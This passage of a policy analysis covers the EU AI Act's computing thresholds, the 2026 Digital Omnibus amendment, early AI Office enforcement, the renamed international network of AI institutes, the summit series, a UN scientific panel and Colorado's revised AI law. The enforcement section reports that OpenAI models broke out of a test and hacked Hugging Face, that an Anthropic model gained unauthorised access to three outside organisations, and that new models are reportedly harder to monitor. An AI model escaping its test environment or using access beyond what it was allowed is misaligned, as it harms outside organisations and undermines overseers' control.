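*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) suggests that the Commission probably left the classification of general-purpose models loose deliberately, to allow for new technology. The Commission had already raised its guideline for what counts as a general-purpose model from 10^22 operations in a draft to 10^23. A duty to "assess and mitigate" risks can likewise cover dangers that nobody had thought of in 2023, which a fixed list of tests could not.

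Companies still need guidance in the meantime. The code was supposed to provide it, but parts of the code need explaining too. In October 2026, more than fifteen months after the code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how to interpret just one of the code's commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The study distinguishes four such responsibilities and adds a detailed checklist.

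### Whether the power of revision is an answer

Defenders of the Act can reply that lawmakers expected to get things wrong and provided for corrections. As the law is written, this is a strong reply for the threshold. It is the number most likely to become outdated, but it is also among the easiest parts of the Act to change, since the Commission can act without a new law. Under the final text, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary, whereas the December draft only allowed it to.

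The Commission has been slow to update the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that in July 2025 it was planning to brief member states on an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. That October, Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26, the figure negotiators had dropped in 2023, with a review twice a year. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year, but not work on the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected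 tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

The Commission has reasonable grounds to hesitate before changing the threshold. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, while the office's small staff is a reason to raise it. Companies also plan large training runs well in advance, and changing the threshold twice a year would make the law harder to predict. Still, the words "when necessary" leave the timing to the Commission, and the threshold will not be corrected unless the Commission uses its power.

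The reply is even weaker for the vague duties. The Commission can issue guidelines and revise the code, but it cannot change the definition of systemic risk or the list of duties by delegated act. Those changes require a new regulation. Parliament and the Council passed one in 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, but left Article 51 and its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations unchanged.

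## What the EU postponed and kept when it amended the AI Act in 2026

The European Commission proposed to amend the AI Act on 19 November 2025, less than 16 months after the Act entered into force and before most of it applied. The amendment, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses, which the Commission had first proposed in 2021, but barely changed the rules for general-purpose models, which negotiators had added late and in haste.

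### Why the Commission reopened the Act

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but companies could not yet find out in detail how to meet them because the European standards meant to turn the Act's general requirements into technical ones were late. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter* reports that by early November 2025 the two standards bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, had announced exceptional measures to speed up the work. According to the law firm Cooley, industry and member states had both raised serious concerns about the pace, since companies would have had to prove compliance without finished benchmarks.

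Many national governments were late too, missing the 2 August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce the high-risk rules. Hanane Taidi, who leads an association of testing and inspection companies, told Armangau, in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, that until those authorities exist, nobody can approve the independent firms meant to check high-risk products. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point was, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The recitals of the European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), give both delays as reasons for postponement and add that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

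The Commission was also cutting rules in many other fields. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the final adoption, traces the amendment to reports on Europe's economy by two former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, and to a November 2024 declaration in which EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". Since February 2025 the Commission had put forward ten "omnibus" packages, on subjects from farming to chemicals and defence. The EU would therefore probably have loosened the AI Act somewhat even if the standards had arrived on time.

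It is unclear how much American pressure contributed. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary had told his department's AI centre to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation, so European officials knew Washington's view. The CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the proposed delay but wanted "bolder" action, including a higher computing threshold for models with systemic risk, which it did not get. Neither the regulation nor the Council's statement mentions American objections, though official texts rarely would. The rules for general-purpose models, which weigh most on the leading American laboratories, barely changed, and this is a better reason to doubt that the objections were decisive.

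### From proposal to law in 247 days

Parliament and the Council each settled a negotiating position in March 2026. An agreement expected in late April was delayed because they disagreed about products that already have their own EU safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Parliament wanted to exempt all such products from most of the AI Act. The deal reached in early May did this only for machinery.

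Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, 247 days after the proposal, whereas the original Act had taken more than three years. It entered into force three days later, six days before the high-risk duties would have started.

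As usual, the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council could each have blocked the amendment. Many others took part but could not block it. Parliament's resolution lists opinions from the European Central Bank, two EU advisory committees and three of Parliament's own committees. The Council had promised in a letter of 13 May to accept Parliament's text if it matched the deal, so a single reading was enough.

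The need for three institutions to agree usually protects an existing rule, which in this case was the timetable. If any of them had refused, the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August without the standards. Opponents of the delay therefore only had to hold up the text for a few weeks, not win the argument. Hardly anyone tried, and only 9 per cent of the votes cast, including abstentions, were against. Abstentions made up more than a quarter of the total, which suggests a good deal of unease but little will to force the original date.

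Acting quickly had a drawback here too. Francine Cunningham of the law firm Bird & Bird told Armangau that the omnibus procedure bypasses the impact assessments and consultations that EU proposals normally need. By that standard, legislators prepared the amendment less carefully than the rules it postponed.

### What changed

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
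| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products, such as lifts or toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
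| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Bans on AI systems that make certain sexual images | None | 2 December 2026 |

The new dates for high-risk systems delay the duties and also exempt more systems from them. Under the Act, a system already on the market when the duties start does not have to meet them unless its design later changes significantly. Suppose a company launches a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027. Under the original timetable, the program would have had to comply from its first day. Now the company can keep selling it for years without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design stays much the same. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) The amendment also makes clear that one unit sold before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same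 type and model. The effect of the exemption depends on what counts as a significant change, since companies update most software constantly.

Other changes are permanent too. Most of the Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machines by August 2028. A narrower definition of "safety component" keeps some products, such as those whose AI only makes them more convenient, out of the high-risk class. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures to help them learn.

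The Commission had wanted to go further and drop companies' duty to train staff altogether, but Parliament insisted on keeping the softer version, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Commission also proposed that companies no longer have to register systems they themselves judge not to be high-risk. Parliament and the Council kept the registration but simplified it.

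Parliament and the Council both added the new bans in March 2026; the Commission's proposal had not included them. Two months earlier, the Commission had opened an investigation into the social network X after manipulated sexual images made with its AI tool Grok appeared there (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The bans cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They apply to tools built for the purpose, and also to general image generators if such results are foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. The bans were another late addition to the Act, and legislators agreed on them in about two months.

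The amendments gave the AI Office more power. It alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise several areas, including policing, border control and banking. For the systems in its charge, the office can inspect a company's premises, order access to its AI, make its promises binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. The regulation entitles the office to "adequate resources" but gives no figure, leaving the amount to the normal budget.

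### Whether the rules for general-purpose models stayed intact

The amendment leaves the chapter on general-purpose models unchanged except for the paragraph on how the Commission reviews codes of practice. The Commission can no longer approve a code through an implementing act and must publish its own assessment of whether the code is adequate. According to the recitals, approval was unnecessary because following a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

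The amendment does not change the articles on developers' duties (53 and 55), enforcement (88 to 94) or fines for model providers (101). Its changes to Article 113, which sets the Act's starting dates, concern only the bans, the high-risk rules and some technical adjustments to other laws. The general starting date remained 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

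The amended Act still gives models released before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. This gap matters little for the most advanced models, because developers replace them quickly.

### The first four months of enforcement

Before August the AI Office had relied on persuasion, with mixed results. In March 2026 one of its officials said some smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information, including the training data summary the Act requires (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The European Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and planned to continue them after gaining its new powers.

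The office used those powers within about three weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models against theft, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

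The requests came after OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the Act for Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

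In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies under scrutiny. The requests to them concerned the Hugging Face case and a second one, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of press reports. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

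These cases may test whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises. The duties for general-purpose models apply to models on the EU market, and a model still in testing may not be on any market yet. If the companies won that argument, the Commission's powers would not cover some of the accidents that worry people most.

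By late November, every enforcement step the Commission had made public was a request for information. In an open letter, three non-profits, two members of Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to support the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Their worry is fair, since the office has so few people to evaluate models. Still, the requests are much stronger than any the British or American institute could send, because neither has a legal right to an answer.

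### Why the older part slipped and the newer part held

The high-risk duties depended on standards bodies writing the standards, governments naming authorities, and those authorities approving inspectors to check products. A delay at any step held up the rest. The rules for general-purpose models needed only a code of practice and one enforcer in Brussels. These models had no official standards either, but developers could rely on the code instead, although it came late.

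The two sets of rules also cover very different numbers of companies. The strictest rules for models apply to a small group of large developers, which can settle unclear points directly with the AI Office. That was the purpose of the technical talks. The high-risk duties apply to anyone who supplies software for uses such as hiring, lending and exams, including many small European firms. Delaying those duties had supporters in every member state, while a delay for the biggest model developers would have helped mostly American companies, which have less support in the Council.

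Timing also mattered. When the Commission made its proposal, the duties for general-purpose models had already applied for more than three months, and most of the leading Western developers had signed the code. The high-risk duties had not started, so postponing them saved companies money without undoing anything. This fits Pierson's argument that rules get harder to reverse once people have adapted to them, although a few months is little time to adapt. The Commission also had its own interest in keeping the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, because it enforces them and institutions rarely propose to delay their own powers.

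The accidents of summer 2026 cannot be the reason, because Parliament and the Council had adopted the amendment before OpenAI confirmed the hack. There is also no sign that long drafting made the high-risk rules more durable. The drafters had years to work on the wording, but they badly underestimated how long it would take to build the institutions the rules depended on. The two parts of the Act differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show how much any one difference mattered. The comparison does count against the view that the rules legislators write fastest are the first to be reversed.

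### Sequencing or deregulation

The Commission presented its proposal as a way to ensure "timely, smooth, and proportionate implementation", and the final regulation contains an assurance that the level of protection does not fall. Critics objected from the first day. Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, called the proposal "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial rules, warned that someone could be refused a loan because of a biased model and never know that was the reason.

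The Commission's description of the changes as sequencing fits the new dates well. It had wanted to tie the high-risk duties to the standards, so that they would begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that the necessary tools were ready. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates because companies can plan around them. The description fits the rest of the package less well. The exemption for machinery and the weaker duty to train staff are unrelated to waiting for standards, and systems exempt from the high-risk rules because they went on sale before December 2027 may stay exempt permanently. Norwood's borrower would still have the protection of EU data law, but not the Act's specific safeguards.

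"Deregulation" is therefore a reasonable word for part of the amendment, but Reyna's charge about Big Tech does not fit the final law. He was reacting to the November proposal, part of a wider package that also included changes to data protection. The final AI regulation gave the largest developers no relief from their duties as model providers, put more of their products under the AI Office, and added a ban that applies to their image generators. Large technology companies do benefit from the delay if they sell high-risk systems, as does every smaller firm that sells them.

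The fixed dates could also lead to a second delay, because under the regulation the high-risk duties start in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on how companies should monitor their systems after sale. If it publishes at the deadline, companies will have three months to use the guidance before the duties start. In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems will have to carry out, and it is taking comments until 15 January 2027.

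## The international network of institutes and the summit series

The EU's AI Office belongs to an international network of ten public bodies that work on testing advanced AI. The network grew out of the summits that began at Bletchley Park, and its members launched it in November 2024 with "safety" in its name. They removed the word a little over a year later, and the summits dropped it too. Other countries had meanwhile set up institutes modelled on the British and American ones, and several of these kept "safety" in their names.

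### How other countries copied the model

By mid-2024 Japan and Singapore had followed the UK and the US in setting up safety institutes, as the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, noted. Four more countries did so between November 2024 and January 2025.

| Country | Founded | Legal form | In the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 14 February 2024 | Unit inside a public agency for information technology | Yes |
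| Singapore | May 2024 | New role for a research centre at Nanyang Technological University | Yes |
| Canada | 12 November 2024 | Part of the federal industry department | Yes |
| South Korea | 27 November 2024 | Part of a state-funded research institute | Yes |
| India | 30 January 2025 (announced) | Group of universities and institutes under a government AI programme | No |
| France | 31 January 2025 | Joint programme of existing public bodies | Yes |

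Governments set up six institutes in twelve months, and the legal forms they chose explain much of the speed. None of them waited for a law. Singapore designated a centre that had existed since 2022 as its institute. France brought together its cybersecurity agency, a computing research institute, the national measurement laboratory and a unit that studies digital platforms, without creating a new legal entity.

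South Korea gave its institute a firmer legal basis a month after it opened, when the National Assembly passed a general law on AI. The law allows the science minister to operate a safety institute but does not require it.

The French institute's name in English is the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. France adopted "security" two weeks before Peter Kyle renamed the British institute, and "evaluation" ten months before the network did, though the French word *sécurité* can mean either safety or security. Singapore and Canada still called theirs safety institutes in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK institute, AISI.

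### The network and its new name

Ten countries and the EU signed a statement on cooperation in AI safety science at the second summit, in Seoul, on 21 May 2024. The signatories listed in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) include Germany and Italy, which did not join the resulting network. Kenya joined the network without having signed the statement. The accompanying declaration, in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), also backed efforts to create or expand safety institutes.

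The network held its first meeting in San Francisco that November, 184 days after the Seoul statement, so it took about as long to found as the British institute. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Several of them had no body called an institute at the time. South Korea's opened six days later and France's in January, while Australia announced one only in November 2025. The mission statement covers such members with the phrase "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices".

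The statement *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Government of Canada, 2024) set out four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members promised to pursue all four only "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". They signed no treaty, so any of them could leave.

Joint testing began before the San Francisco meeting, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes led an exercise on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. It covered general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. Further exercises in 2025 covered AI agents and more languages. The members mainly wanted to find out why testers get different results from the same model, and they found that small differences in test setup affected the results.

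The network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025. MLex reported the change in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It mentions trust, adoption and jobs but does not mention risk. The US had been the network's first chair, and the UK now became its coordinator, a role it held through 2026.

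The network's purpose narrowed along with its name. In 2024 its members wanted to understand the risks of advanced AI and "suggest solutions", but after San Diego they concentrated on measurement. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed on eight points, most of them good laboratory practice. For example, testers should decide what a test is for before they run it and report their uncertainty. The members could not agree on how flexible report templates should be, or on whether every test needs a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm.

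The second disagreement is about the theory of harm, which explains how a test result relates to a real danger. If a model scores 80 per cent on a set of questions about viruses, a tester needs such a theory to say whether the model brings an amateur closer to making a weapon. An organisation founded to reduce AI risks would presumably have expected its tests to address those risks.

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed its first best-practice guide for outside evaluators. The guide covers choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, and drawing out a model's full ability so that a weak test does not make a dangerous model look harmless. It builds on guidance from NIST, so the US still influences the network's methods. Individual institutes took up some of the questions left over from San Diego. Canada's institute argued for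 publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass a model's safeguards.

All ten founding members still belonged in July 2026.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

The summits changed their name sooner than the network did, and every host chose a new one.

| Place and date | Official name | Signatories of the main declaration | UK and US |
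|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 governments and the EU | Both signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 10 countries and the EU | Both signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | 61 countries | Neither signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | About 90 countries and organisations | Both signed |

The figures for the first two come from Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. A larger group of 27 countries and the EU agreed a second text in Seoul, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), available in "The World and Japan" Database. Its title already put innovation and inclusivity next to safety almost nine months before the Paris summit, so the shift in emphasis began well before Donald Trump returned to office.

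In Paris the co-hosts, France and India, asked countries to sign a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* counted 61 signatories, including China, Japan, Australia and Canada. The US and the UK refused for different reasons. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, reported Vice President Vance's warning that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, along with his complaints about ideological bias and the cost of complying with EU rules. The British prime minister's spokesman said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. British officials objected to the text's vagueness rather than to too much governance, so their statements don't support describing the refusals as a joint Anglo-American turn against safety.

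Both countries signed the declaration in Delhi a year later, when there was less to object to. The text published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety". Its section on "secure and trusted AI" recognises industry-led measures and a shared collection of technical tools. The embassy lists 89 endorsers, including China, Russia and Iran. New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, later gave the total as 91.

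Companies' promises changed in the same direction. In Seoul, leading developers had promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to publish plans for handling severe risks. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes two promises in the Delhi equivalent, the Frontier AI Impact Commitments: to publish anonymised data on how people use AI, and to test models better in underrepresented languages. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people had discussed loss of control and child safety in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected centralised oversight in his speech and encouraged other countries to build on American technology.

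India had good reasons for a different agenda. Most countries do not build frontier models, and for many of them access to computing power is a more immediate problem than a laboratory losing control of its system. A summit that attracts 90 signatories will reflect those priorities. But a declaration that the US, China and Russia can all accept requires very little of them.

The next host, Switzerland, has dropped the slogans from the summit's title. It will hold the "Geneva AI Summit" on 21 and 22 June 2027, and officials chose the name to suggest inclusivity and neutrality, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*. The motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust" (La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026)). The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

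### "Safety" returns in November 2026

The word "safety" returned outside the summit series on 9 November 2026, when a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security. The declaration names loss of control among the risks to reduce. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states that day and said the text was still open to endorsement. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, but the US, Google and Meta were not listed.

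The signatories gave the renamed network a role in making evaluation methods and results easier to compare across countries. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, though the US centre had by then stopped publishing its own. Developers promised to have mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. These written commitments go well beyond those made in Delhi, but the declaration is a diplomatic statement with no penalty for ignoring it, and only four of the network's ten members had signed.

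### Two scientific panels

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, a little over six months later, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include researchers from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and Concordia AI in Beijing. The report still has "safety" in its title, though two summits since Bletchley have dropped the word from their names.

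The UK institute hosts the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, although the institute dropped "safety" from its own name in February 2025. The arrangement is fragile because no treaty or international resolution obliges Britain to continue it, and a minister could end it to spend the money on something else.

The United Nations took much longer to set up its own bodies. In September 2024 the General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It took another 338 days to agree how they would work, in its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), and 170 more to appoint the panel's 40 members. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel summarises existing research but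 does not tell governments what to do, and its remit excludes military AI.

The US let the resolution founding the UN's AI panel and dialogue pass by consensus in August 2025, although it could have asked for a vote, as it did that same day on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states (United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). It had changed its position by February 2026, when its delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" and demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay siding with the US.

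No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so the most powerful state in AI could not block the panel by objecting to it. The panel then published a preliminary report and presented it at the first dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The event drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Bengio also co-chairs this panel, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded.

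The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) describes both UN bodies as "firmly in place", which may be a little early. Under the founding resolution, the secretary-general is to support them "within existing resources", and any other funding depends on donations. The resolution also allows the Assembly to decide whether their terms continue at a review that the centre dates to September 2027, well before the first members' terms end in February 2029. The panel took 508 days to staff and could face a vote on its future about 19 months later. Still, closing it would require a majority of states, whereas one minister could withdraw the secretariat from Bengio's other report.

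### Whether copying protects the institutes

Having institutes in several countries may protect the network from a reversal by any one government. A British minister can reshape the British institute but not Singapore's, and if one government closed its institute, the others could keep running. There is some evidence for this. Singapore and Canada kept their institutes' names after Britain and the United States changed theirs, and Australia announced a new "AI Safety Institute" within weeks of the San Diego meeting. When the American government lost interest in global governance, the network could turn to Britain for a coordinator.

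A less comforting reading is that the network follows its strongest members. It dropped "safety" from its name ten months after the UK institute did and six months after the US one. No government has publicly said that the US asked for the new name, so the timing is only suggestive. But the present US administration can more easily belong to a network for "measurement" than to one for "safety", and keeping the US in mattered a lot to the other members because most of the leading developers are American.

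Ten institutes are safer than one only if they can fail independently, and they mostly cannot where access to new models is concerned. When the White House asked laboratories to withhold models in September 2026, even the British institute, the best connected outside the US, had to wait 17 days. An institute in Nairobi or Ottawa would have had no better claim to access. Having several institutes helps preserve staff, methods and a form of organisation that some later government might want to use, but it does little to protect the supply of models to test.

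The UN vote is the clearest case of other countries declining to follow the US. Canada, Australia, Israel and South Korea all joined the EU's statement welcoming the panel that Washington opposed. But the panel needs only published research, which American companies and agencies can't cut off as easily as they can early access to a model.

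## State AI laws in Colorado and New York changed before taking effect

Colorado passed an AI law in 2024, and New York passed one in 2025. Within two years, each state removed its law's strongest duties and moved its start date to 1 January 2027.

### Colorado's 37-day law

Robert Rodriguez, a Democrat in the Colorado Senate, introduced Senate Bill 24-205 on 10 April 2024, and the Senate passed it on 3 May. On 8 May, the last day of the session, the House passed an amended version by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate accepted the changes, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislatures, reports that the bill was modeled on a Connecticut proposal, and that a veto threat on 7 May had left that proposal with almost no chance of becoming law.

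The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make or play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Companies that build these systems (developers) or use them (deployers) had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful treatment or impact that disadvantages a person or group. A deployer that ran a risk management programme, assessed each system's impact, checked each system every year and met several other conditions would count as having taken reasonable care unless someone showed otherwise.

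Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former technology entrepreneur, signed the bill on 17 May, 37 days after its introduction, although industry groups had asked him to reject it. He told lawmakers that he was signing "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). He accepted the aim of preventing discrimination and hoped to start a national conversation, but he feared that the rules would hold back a growing industry. The duties were due to start on 1 February 2026, and Polis urged industry leaders and others to use the time before then to "fine tune the provisions". MultiState noted that the delay left two legislative sessions for significant changes.

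### From postponement to replacement

Companies quickly took up the governor's invitation. A week after the signing, trade associations complained in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) that the "overwhelming majority" of their concerns remained unaddressed. By December, BSA, a software industry group, had a marked-up copy of the act. Legislators considered changes in their regular 2025 session but could not agree on any.

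Polis then put the law on the agenda of a special session in August 2025. Rodriguez introduced a full replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning measures effective no later than June 30, 2026, to increase transparency*, which would have eliminated the 2024 provisions and written new rules for "algorithmic decision systems". After six days the Democratic majority postponed the substantive changes until 2026, as The Colorado Sun (2025) reported, and passed only a new start date of 30 June 2026. The final text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), delayed every duty but kept the bill's original title, which refers to measures "to increase transparency for algorithmic systems".

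In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, partly because it considered the term "algorithmic discrimination" unconstitutionally vague. The US Justice Department also challenged the law in court. On 27 April a federal court temporarily barred enforcement while the case continued (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Colorado replaced the law before any court decided the suits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

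Rodriguez and his colleagues introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, four days after the court order. A bipartisan committee had already recommended the changes, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), so the timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuit was decisive. The EU's agreement to delay its own high-risk duties, which Goodwin mentions as background, came in May, too late to have prompted the committee's recommendation.

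The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the Senate passed the replacement by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6. Polis signed it on 14 May, 13 days after its introduction, which was about a third of the time the state had taken to make the law it repealed. Rodriguez told CBS News (2026) that the first version had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was "maybe a little bit ahead of" his time.

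| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing algorithmic discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No such duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Impact assessments and yearly checks by deployers | Part of showing reasonable care | None |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | None |
| Telling people that software helps to decide | Yes | Yes, and a prominent public notice is enough |
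| Correcting wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of an unfavourable decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Start | 1 February 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Colorado postponed its AI law, then repealed it and replaced it with a narrower one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

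The loss matters most when discrimination shows up only in a pattern across many decisions. For example, a hiring program might reject older applicants twice as often as equally qualified younger ones. The 2024 act would have required the employer to check for such a pattern every year and report any it found to the attorney general. Under the 2026 act, each rejected applicant can learn that a program played a part, correct wrong data and request a human review. But the act doesn't require anyone to compare rejection rates by age, and applicants can't see the difference from their own cases.

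The new law is stricter in a few ways. It has no exemption for small businesses that use these systems, according to Alston & Bird (2026). A deployer must explain an unfavourable decision in plain language within 30 days. If someone wins a discrimination case, developers and deployers share the liability according to their fault. The law voids contracts that shift one company's share onto the other.

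Enforcement of Colorado's law looks limited. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as signed, gives the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually offer a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027, the day the law's duties start, to write rules on explanations and human review.

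Under a literal reading of the text, the 2024 duties came into force on 30 June 2026, because the repeal does not take effect until January 2027. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Attorney General Phillip Weiser, the only official who could enforce them, had confirmed that he would not do so that summer.

### New York's ban on dangerous releases

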